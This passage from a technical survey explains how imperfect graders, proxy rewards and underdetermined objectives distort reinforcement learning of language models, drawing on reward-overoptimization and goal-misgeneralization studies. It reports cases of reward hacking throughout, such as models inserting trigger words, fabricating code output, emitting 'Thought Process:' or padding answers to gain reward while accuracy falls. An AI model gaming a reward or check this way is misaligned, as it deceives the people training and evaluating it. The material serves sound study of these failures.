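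The two graders with $J = 0.3$ also show that $J$ alone doesn't determine the speed. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, $\sigma$ is 0.19 for the grader that makes only false negatives and 0.44 for the one that makes only false positives. The equation predicts that accuracy will initially rise about 2.3 times as fast with the first grader, and the measured gains were 3.2 and 1.8 points, respectively. Rad and colleagues instead link the difference to how fast errors vanish late in training, but that part of their theory predicts a better result for the second grader, which did worse.

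### Two graders with the same reward curve

The mean reward doesn't show the sign of $J$. The following example is newly derived from the same equation and is not one of Rad and colleagues' experiments.

Suppose two teams train the same model, which starts out correct half the time, using different graders. Grader A passes 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, while grader B passes 40% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. Let $J$ be the pass rate on correct answers minus the pass rate on wrong ones, so $J = 0.3$ for A and $J = -0.3$ for B. If $p$ is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, the mean reward is $0.7 - 0.3p$ under A and $0.4 + 0.3p$ under B, and both start at 0.55.

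$p$ falls under A and rises under B. Under B, the share of *correct* answers follows the same equation as $p$ does under A, so the two mean rewards are equal at every moment.

| Mean reward, both runs | Accuracy under grader A | Accuracy under grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.550 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.625 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.670 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.697 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.700 (limit) | 100% | 0% |

Other curves and repeated runs don't help detect the error either, as in the earlier example where the labels were 2 units too low. In this two-answer model, swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" turns one run into the other, so both runs also have the same gradient norm, entropy and KL divergence from the starting model.

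A grader that is as bad as B on average would be unusual, but the equation applies to each prompt separately. If the answer key for one problem is wrong, the grader fails correct answers and passes answers that match the key, so $J$ is negative for that problem even if the grader does well on the rest. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. The drop in score, averaged over five math benchmarks, grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the keys replaced to 9.8 points with all of them replaced.

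### False positives that a model can learn to trigger

So far, every wrong answer to a prompt has had the same chance of passing. Real graders tend to have specific weaknesses, such as accepting any response that contains a certain phrase. Rad and colleagues also give a more general equation, which tracks many kinds of answers. With $p_i$ as the share of kind $i$, $r_i$ as its pass rate and $\bar r$ as the mean reward, it reads

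$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\,p_i\Big[p_i(r_i-\bar r) - \sum_j p_j^2(r_j-\bar r)\Big]$$

Another new calculation applies this equation to a grader with one blind spot. Suppose a model answers a hard problem correctly 5% of the time, and the grader passes 90% of these correct answers. Another 5% of the model's answers are wrong in one particular way, and the grader always passes them. The remaining 90% are spread thinly over many other wrong answers, which the grader always fails. At the start, the grader passes only about 5% of wrong answers, so $J$ is about 0.85.

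At first, correct answers and always-passing wrong answers both become more common, replacing answers that fail. The wrong ones increase faster because they pass more often. In a numerical solution, accuracy peaks at about 15% and then falls to zero. $J$ is still about 0.5 when the decline begins, so a positive $J$ doesn't guarantee that accuracy is rising when wrong answers differ in their pass rates.

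Eventually the model gives only wrong answers that the grader accepts. Every completion passes, so the mean reward is 1.0 and the reward no longer produces any gradient. The run has converged perfectly by the usual measures of stability, but its accuracy is zero. Wrong answers now pass 100% of the time and correct ones would pass 90% of the time, so $J$ has fallen to −0.1.

The outcome also depends on the starting shares. If the model starts out correct half the time and the always-passing wrong answer makes up 1% of its output, the share of correct answers grows at first and the share of that wrong answer shrinks. In theory the wrong answer still dominates eventually, because it has the higher pass rate, but that could take far more steps than anyone would run. With a finite number of samples, the model might stop producing it altogether.

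In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed both outcomes in real training. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimal numbers, a task whose answers they could check exactly. With a perfect grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then built specific errors into the grader.

In one setting reported by Gupta and Joshi, the grader passed any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly," the models put it at the start of mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy leveled off too low, ending at 64.3% against 85.6% with the perfect grader. When the word was "python," the models began writing Python-like code, which they could not run, and made up its output. Their final accuracy was 0.6%.

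To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to responses containing the trigger. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases:

- Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, because rewarding them reinforced behavior that usually produced wrong answers.
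- Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. Once nearly every response contained the phrase and passed, there was little signal left to improve the arithmetic.
- Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and also led to a plateau.
- Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded, and training continued normally.

The initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. In another setting, the grader accepted answers close to the correct number. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stalled. When Egashira and colleagues limited the error to near misses on one side of the correct number, the initial false positive rate fell but the final accuracy got worse. They suggest that the one-sided error pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

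False negatives were much less harmful, even when they were extreme. One grader rejected every response in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. Both then learned the arithmetic, though more slowly. Correct answers can still earn a reward in this setting, so the model can get around the error without giving wrong answers.

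Egashira and colleagues deliberately put these errors into a simple task. Gupta and Joshi also collect cases in which models found weaknesses that nobody had planted. In one case, a language model used as a grader tended to accept responses with generic openings, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another such grader, five of ten runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Gaining reward by exploiting a flaw like this, instead of doing the task, is called *reward hacking*.

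Models don't always learn to exploit a consistent grader error. In another study from the survey, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20, and the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. The reward curve overstated the models' skill, but training did little damage. The models apparently found no dependable way to write wrong programs that passed the tests.

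### When noise is tolerable

Errors that a model cannot learn to trigger often do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and added noise to the unit-test results. In their main experiment, each time a prompt came up, they chose at random whether to invert every test result for all of its completions.

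Performance was measured as the average share of unit tests passed on 90 other problems, using accurate results. Without noise, the score late in training was 0.890. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups inverted, fell by about 2 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above.

Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of all its advantages without changing their relative sizes. If this happens with probability $\epsilon$, the average advantage is $1 - 2\epsilon$ times the original. At 20% noise, the average update before clipping still points in the right direction and has 60% of its original size. This matches the scaling by $J$ in Rad and colleagues' model, since $J = 1 - 2\epsilon$ here.

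Noise on individual completions did more harm than noise on whole groups. With the results of 10% of completions inverted, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when the same rate of noise was applied to whole groups and 0.900 without noise. Errors in individual results scramble the ranking within a group, so two graders with equal error rates can produce different learning signals.

The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The main experiment used three to six seeds per setting, but many of the others used only one. In the main experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, which does not rule out a loss of nearly three points. Because Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time, their controlled experiments did not test a grader that makes the same mistake on every answer of a given kind.

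Two language models served as graders, each in a single run. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the grader kept rising. This pattern is consistent with reward hacking but doesn't prove it, because the score and the reward come from different problems and different graders.

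Tolerance of noise also depends on the model. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions inverted, against 75.85% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted. At that noise level $J$ is 0.4, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts slower learning but no collapse.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows its grader's error rates, it can try to correct the updates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They write $\rho_0$ for the false positive rate and $\rho_1$ for the false negative rate, and assume that $\rho_0 + \rho_1 < 1$, so $J$ is positive.

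The *backward correction* replaces the observed reward $\tilde R$ with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. Correct answers pass 80% of the time, so their corrected reward averages 1. Wrong answers pass 10% of the time, so theirs averages 0. Any single reward may still be wrong, but the errors cancel on average.

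The method gets noisy when the denominator is small, because dividing by it magnifies random variation. It also needs both error rates, and false positives are often hard to count. The *forward correction* needs only $\rho_1$. It multiplies the gradient of a completion's log-probability by $\rho_1$ if the completion passed and by $\rho_1 - 1$ if it failed. In the same example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, which average to zero for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. The average update therefore makes wrong answers less likely and points in the same direction as an update with perfect grading.

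GRPO's normalization would undo the backward correction if the correction were applied first, because the correction shifts all rewards by the same amount and rescales them by the same factor. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the normalized advantages.

During training, a small language model rechecked a random sample of the rule-based checker's rejections, and the results were used to estimate the false negative rate. Combining this estimate with the forward correction raised average scores on six math benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone, across four models. Training with the small language model as the only grader produced lower scores than the rule-based checker for all four, and left Llama-3.2-3B at 8.7%, below its 12.6% before training.

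The corrections also worked when false negatives depended on the answer's format, even though they assume constant error rates. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the corrected versions raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

Neither correction can remove a specific blind spot, because both treat all passing answers alike. A wrong answer that always passes gets the same credit as a correct one that passes. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested these corrections against false positives that a model can exploit. The forward correction also failed on answer keys that repeated the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

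In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect grader every ten steps mostly let runs that would have plateaued keep improving, though with a delay. Preventing collapse required using the perfect grader every second step, and in most cases the models still produced the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

### Rewards that contain no information

If a grader passes answers at random, $J$ is zero and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no systematic change. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found large improvements anyway. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

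| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers pass | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the model's own majority answer pass | 27.1 |
| Only answers that match a known wrong answer pass | 24.1 |
| Every answer passes with probability 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format passes | 13.8 |

With the coin-toss reward, the expected mean reward is 0.5 at every step, whatever the model writes. The reward curve would be flat apart from sampling noise while accuracy climbed by 21 points, and it would be just as flat if accuracy fell. The same rewards brought little or no improvement to most Llama and OLMo models, and made some worse.

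Shao and colleagues looked for an explanation in what Qwen had learned before reinforcement learning. Qwen often wrote Python code to work through math problems, even though it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with spurious rewards.

That does not explain how random rewards could favor one style over another. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. Clipping can amplify behavior that was already likely, even when the rewards carry no information. Rad and colleagues' equation omits this effect because it assumes very small steps.

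*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains from random and wrong rewards to contamination, meaning that the test problems had appeared in the model's earlier training data. It reproduced those gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little or even negative effect for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

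Shao and colleagues' own results fit this account fairly well. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a math competition, random rewards and wrong answer keys each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

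Low baselines may also have exaggerated the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official prompt format sharply lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, so part of the improvement could come from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement-learning results, including this one. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples.

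Contamination may not fully explain the effect of random rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that random rewards can help some models outside the Qwen family, and that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasizes the starting model, because some random updates may reinforce useful behavior that the model can already produce in response to a prompt.

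Researchers disagree about why scores rose, though nobody claims that random rewards taught the models mathematics. The studies use different models, prompts and clipping settings, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new reward signals on several model families, because a higher benchmark score for Qwen doesn't show that the reward was informative.

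## Why proxy and intended objectives separate under optimization

Training can make a proxy objective stop tracking the intended one. For example, longer human-written answers may be better on average, because people who know more have more to say. But a model rewarded for length can add words without making its answers better.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *Goodhart's law* is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

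*Regressional* Goodhart comes from random error in the measure. Suppose a program generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one that scores highest under a reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences. The winner is probably a good answer, but its score probably also includes a random error in its favor, and so overstates its quality.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases unlike those where the measure worked. A reward model is trained on ordinary answers, so its scores for strange ones can be far off. In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert mentions models that repeat rare tokens because these happen to trigger high scores.

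The length example is a case of *causal* Goodhart. Knowledge makes answers both longer and better, so length predicts quality. Training that rewards length makes answers longer without making the model more knowledgeable, so length no longer reliably predicts quality.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by visitors' votes. According to Lambert, Meta reached second place in April 2025 with a variant of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for those voters and wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The model Meta released later placed far down the ranking. An optimizer doesn't need goals of its own to find a flaw in a reward, so many cases of reward hacking fit the extremal or causal variant better.

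### Selecting on a noisy measure

A simple model of a proxy is $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is an error that is independent of the goal. Suppose $G$ and $\xi$ are both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among candidates whose measure equals $m$, the average goal value is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G)+\text{Var}(\xi)}\,m$$

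If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a measured gain of $m$ means an expected real gain of $m/2$.

With both variances equal to 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average measure of about 4.6 and an average goal value of about 2.3. Choosing directly by the goal would give an average goal value of about 3.2. The measure overstates the gain, but a higher measure still means a higher expected goal value, so stronger selection doesn't reduce it.

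This reassuring result depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, which determines how often extreme errors occur. A candidate can reach a measure of 10 with a goal value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a goal value of 0 and an error of 10. If the errors are normal, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second. If the errors instead have a heavy-tailed probability density proportional to $1/(1+x^2)^2$, which also has a variance of 1, the second is almost 18,000 times as likely as the first.

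| Measure $m$ | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the expected goal peaks at a measure $m$ of around 3 and then falls toward zero, roughly as $4/m$. A candidate that measures 20 is, on average, barely better than one drawn at random. Before selection, the correlation between measure and goal is 0.71 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which case applies.

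El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove similar results for several distributions. They study the correlation between measure and goal among the candidates with the highest measures. With normal errors, this correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. When the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, the expected goal levels off as the measure increases, which they call weak Goodhart. With power-law errors, the expected goal rises and then drops sharply, and the correlation among the top candidates becomes negative, which they call strong Goodhart.

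Strong Goodhart can occur even with a very accurate measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, if the errors follow a power law and the measure's overall correlation with the goal is 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995.

In the table, excessive selection only returns the expected goal value to the average of zero. The outcome can be much worse if the size of extreme errors depends on the goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal value falls without limit as selection gets stricter, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every goal value.

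### The reward-model experiment of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a language model can optimize a reward model before the results get worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They called it the *gold* reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

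1. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred.
2. They trained *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, holding back 10% for validation.
3. They optimized a GPT-3-based language model against a proxy.
4. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

Gao and colleagues optimized the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score typically rose and then fell. They call this *overoptimization*.

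They described the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The starting model has a score of zero. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy's size and training data.

In the reinforcement-learning formula with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the slope is $0.5 - 0.5\log d$, which is zero when $\log d = 1$. The gold score therefore peaks at a KL of $e^2$, or about 7.4, with a value of 1.36. By a KL of 20 it has dropped to 1.12. It returns to zero when $\log d = 2$, at a KL of $e^4$, or about 54.6, where the model is no better than before training. In the experiments, the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to $d$ at high KL, so its curve would show nothing unusual at a KL of 7.4, and finding the peak requires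 gold scores.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies and more preference data generally improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

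Random regressional error can't explain the decline in the gold score if the errors are normally distributed, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that another variant of Goodhart's law is involved.

Overoptimization also differs from overfitting. As Lambert explains, an overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets higher proxy scores even on new examples, but those scores no longer reflect what people want.

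### What later work changed

The 2022 experiment used a separate reward model, but many developers have since used direct alignment algorithms, which skip it and train the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and finds that overoptimization still happens. The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fits these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Even without a separate reward model, the preference data are still a proxy for what people want.

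Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a formula for the effect of the amount of preference data, which the 2022 experiment had not described cleanly. They use a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the true reward can improve by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pN)\}}$$

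where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $N$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits. A model that moves only $K$ nats from its starting point can raise its average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other limit comes from the data. The $N$ comparisons cover at most $2N$ responses, of which about $2pN$ are relevant to a prompt, and the model can't do better than picking the best of these.

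If $pN$ is 1,000, the data limit corresponds to a KL of 7.6, and going beyond that can't raise the maximum gain. Ten times as much data raises the limit to 9.9 and the maximum gain by only 14%. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. In their experiments, the scaling law fits well, with an $R^2$ between 97% and 99%.

The formula describes the best achievable gain, which levels off, and doesn't predict how steeply a particular run will decline past that point. The theory also assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison provides no information about similar responses. Real reward models do generalize between similar responses, so the experimental fit is more persuasive than the derivation.

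### Why a helpful direction can become harmful

The proxy and the goal can also separate without random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) explains this geometrically. The small example below, which is not from the paper, shows the idea.

An assistant can give a precise answer, a padded answer or no answer.

| Behavior | True reward | Proxy reward |
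|---|---|---|
| Precise answer | 2 | 1 |
| Padded answer | 1 | 2 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

The assistant starts by choosing each behavior a third of the time, so both rewards average 1. The fastest way to increase the proxy reward is to replace missing answers with padded ones. Once none are left, the proxy reward averages 1.67 and the true reward 1.33. After that, the proxy reward can only increase by replacing precise answers with padded ones. By the end of training, every answer is padded, the proxy reward is 2, and the true reward is 1.

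Karwowski and colleagues represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The average reward is a linear function of these coordinates, so each reward function has one direction of steepest increase. The possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Inside it, training can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also increases the true reward if the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees.

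Eventually training reaches a face, for instance because the share of missing answers can't fall below zero. It then has to turn and continue along the face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Every later turn brings the same risk, which is greater when the proxy's direction is further from the true reward's.

Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations to see how often optimizing a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones, and created proxies by mixing the true reward with another random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models. It does show that optimizing a flawed proxy often causes no decline in the true reward.

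They also derive a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one. If training moves at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction, the proxy reward increases at $\cos\varphi$ times its maximum rate per unit of distance. The true direction could lie up to $\theta$ further away, so the true reward might be falling once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently, once $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The rule is therefore to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum.

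In the assistant example, the angle is 60 degrees, so training should stop when the rate falls below 87% of the maximum. The rate drops to 50% when no missing answers are left, and the rule stops training there, at the highest true reward on this path, 1.33. A slower rise in the proxy is thus the signal to stop, though engineers often take a flattening reward curve as a sign that a run is converging well. However, the rule measures the rise per unit of change in the policy, not per training step.

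The rule prevented a decline in every simulation, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle $\theta$ could fall. It also needs a valid limit on the angle, which the proxy's training curve can't provide. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from expert judgments or from what is known about how the proxy was learned. If the limit is too low, the rule may provide no protection.

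### What a KL penalty does

Lambert calls the KL penalty the main tool against overoptimization in practice. With a correctly implemented penalty of strength $\beta$ toward the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is the proxy reward for answer $y$. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its proxy reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

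In the assistant example, with the starting policy as the reference, the penalty has the following effect.

| $\beta$ | Precise answers | Padded answers | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.9% | 40.2% | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 1.58 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 11.7% | 86.7% | 1.85 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 1.99 | 1.01 |

Training could settle smoothly at the policy in any row, because the pulls of the reward and the reference model balance there. The penalty also limits the damage, since the true reward is higher with $\beta = 1$ than with no penalty. But padded answers outnumber precise ones in every row, and no choice of $\beta$ changes that, because the penalty only determines how far the model moves toward the answers the proxy favors. Choosing the best $\beta$ also requires knowing the true reward.

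Gao and colleagues found much the same thing when they varied the strength of the KL penalty in their reinforcement-learning runs. The gold score depended only on the KL divergence that the model had reached, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The penalty allowed a higher proxy score at the same divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

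KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of optimization. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for similar results. A small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially at a low KL, while a large change may be unrelated to the reward.

The KL penalty may not even limit the damage if the proxy has heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the reference model has a $10^{-18}$ probability of producing an answer with a proxy reward of at least 1,000,000, and these rewards are pure error. A new policy could produce such answers 0.1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least about 1,000, but its KL divergence from the reference would be only 0.034 nats, so the penalty would barely change. The other 99.9% of its answers would be no better or worse than before.

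*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this problem is general. When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty, yet are no more useful than the original model. Relaxing the penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful if the errors are light-tailed, because extreme rewards are then so rare that the KL penalty for making them more likely outweighs the reward gained.

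Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so their theorem is more a warning about future reward sources than an explanation of past failures. The light-tailed result also doesn't cover every flaw in a proxy. The assistant example has no extreme rewards, yet its true reward still falls when the penalty is too weak.

### Recent runs with rising reward and falling quality

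Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The main task was to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward, *outcome-only*, was based on the structure of a response and strongly favored refusals. An *answer-aware* reward was also based on whether the response contained keywords from a reference answer.

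To judge the results, they used a much larger model with 235 billion parameters. It compared the responses after reinforcement learning with those of the same model before it, and they calculated four measures:

- The *reward hacking rate* is the share of trained responses that the judge classifies as reward hacking.
- The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the same share among only those responses that earned more reward than the earlier model's response.
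- The *reward-oracle gap* is the average change in the judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 10. A negative number means that quality fell.
- The *worse rate* is the share of responses that scored lower than the earlier model's response.

With the outcome-only reward, the smallest model's training reward rose consistently while the judge's scores got worse. Its reward-oracle gap reached −0.98 and its reward hacking rate reached 42.6%. The largest model did better, with a gap of −0.64 and a hacking rate of 18.3%, but 54.9% of its responses were still worse than before training.

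The answer-aware reward produced a positive gap at every model size, but 26.4% of the largest model's responses got worse, which the average of +0.22 does not show. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence to this reward raised the hacking rate at all four sizes, because a response could pass the check by naming objects without using the image correctly.

Yao and colleagues also tested an extreme reward, given only for one exact refusal phrase. At the smallest model size, the RLOO algorithm reached high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. RLOO also had a higher hacking rate than GRPO (67–68% versus 48–53% across model sizes), so optimizing this reward faster and more successfully was a disadvantage.

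In several settings, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall hacking rate. By itself, this shows only that reward gains and hacking tend to occur together. Yao and colleagues take it as proof that reinforcement learning creates failures, but the earlier model might have failed on the same questions. The negative reward-oracle gap is better evidence of harm because it compares the two models directly. All of these figures rely on a language model judge, which may be biased.

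Verma (2026), in the self-published guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes a similar failure in a 4-billion-parameter language model that answers questions using a search tool. The reward was the sum of five parts: points for a correct answer and for basing the answer on the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive tool use, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. The other four parts did not depend on the answer being correct, so the model could collect points for good search behavior while answering wrongly.

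Exact-match accuracy on separate questions fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to about 19.9% at step 1,000. The training score was rising at step 500 and stood at about 0.50 at step 1,000. By then, the score for how well answers matched the retrieved text was about 88%. Verma says the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, but the guide's own timeline describes the model at step 500 as a real early success and marks the training score at step 1,302 as a collapse. Doubling the maximum response length didn't prevent another collapse at step 1,416, which led Verma to blame the reward's structure.

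The solution was to multiply the four behavioral parts by $F\sigma(F)$, where $F$ is the correctness score from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a fully correct one, so good search behavior no longer adds any reward unless the answer is at least partly correct. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. The change can't correct errors in $F$, which remains a proxy for a good answer.

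These numbers come from one practitioner's account and warrant more caution than results from a controlled experiment. Two later evaluations of the project's best checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, a conflict Verma acknowledges but does not resolve. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point drop in the failed run. The same checkpoint scored best in both evaluations, so comparisons within one evaluation may be more reliable than the percentages.

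## When a correct training signal leaves the learned objective undetermined

A model can learn the wrong objective even when the training signal is free of errors from faulty labels, unreliable graders or flawed proxies. This happens when several objectives earn the same rewards in training, so the rewards don't favor the intended one. In reinforcement learning, this failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. The agent still acts competently in a new situation, but it pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

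### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode.

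The intended objective was to collect the coin, so this reward was exactly right. Now imagine a different reward of 10 points for reaching the right end. On every training level the agent reaches the end exactly when it reaches the coin, so any attempt $\tau$ earns the same under both:

$$R_{\text{coin}}(\tau) = R_{\text{end}}(\tau)$$

If two rewards agree throughout training, the optimizer computes the same gradients from either one and, with the same random seed, arrives at the same parameters. Which objective the agent learns therefore depends on something other than the reward, such as which image features the network learns most easily.

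Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent still ran to the right end and generally ignored the coin, and it did so consistently across several training seeds.

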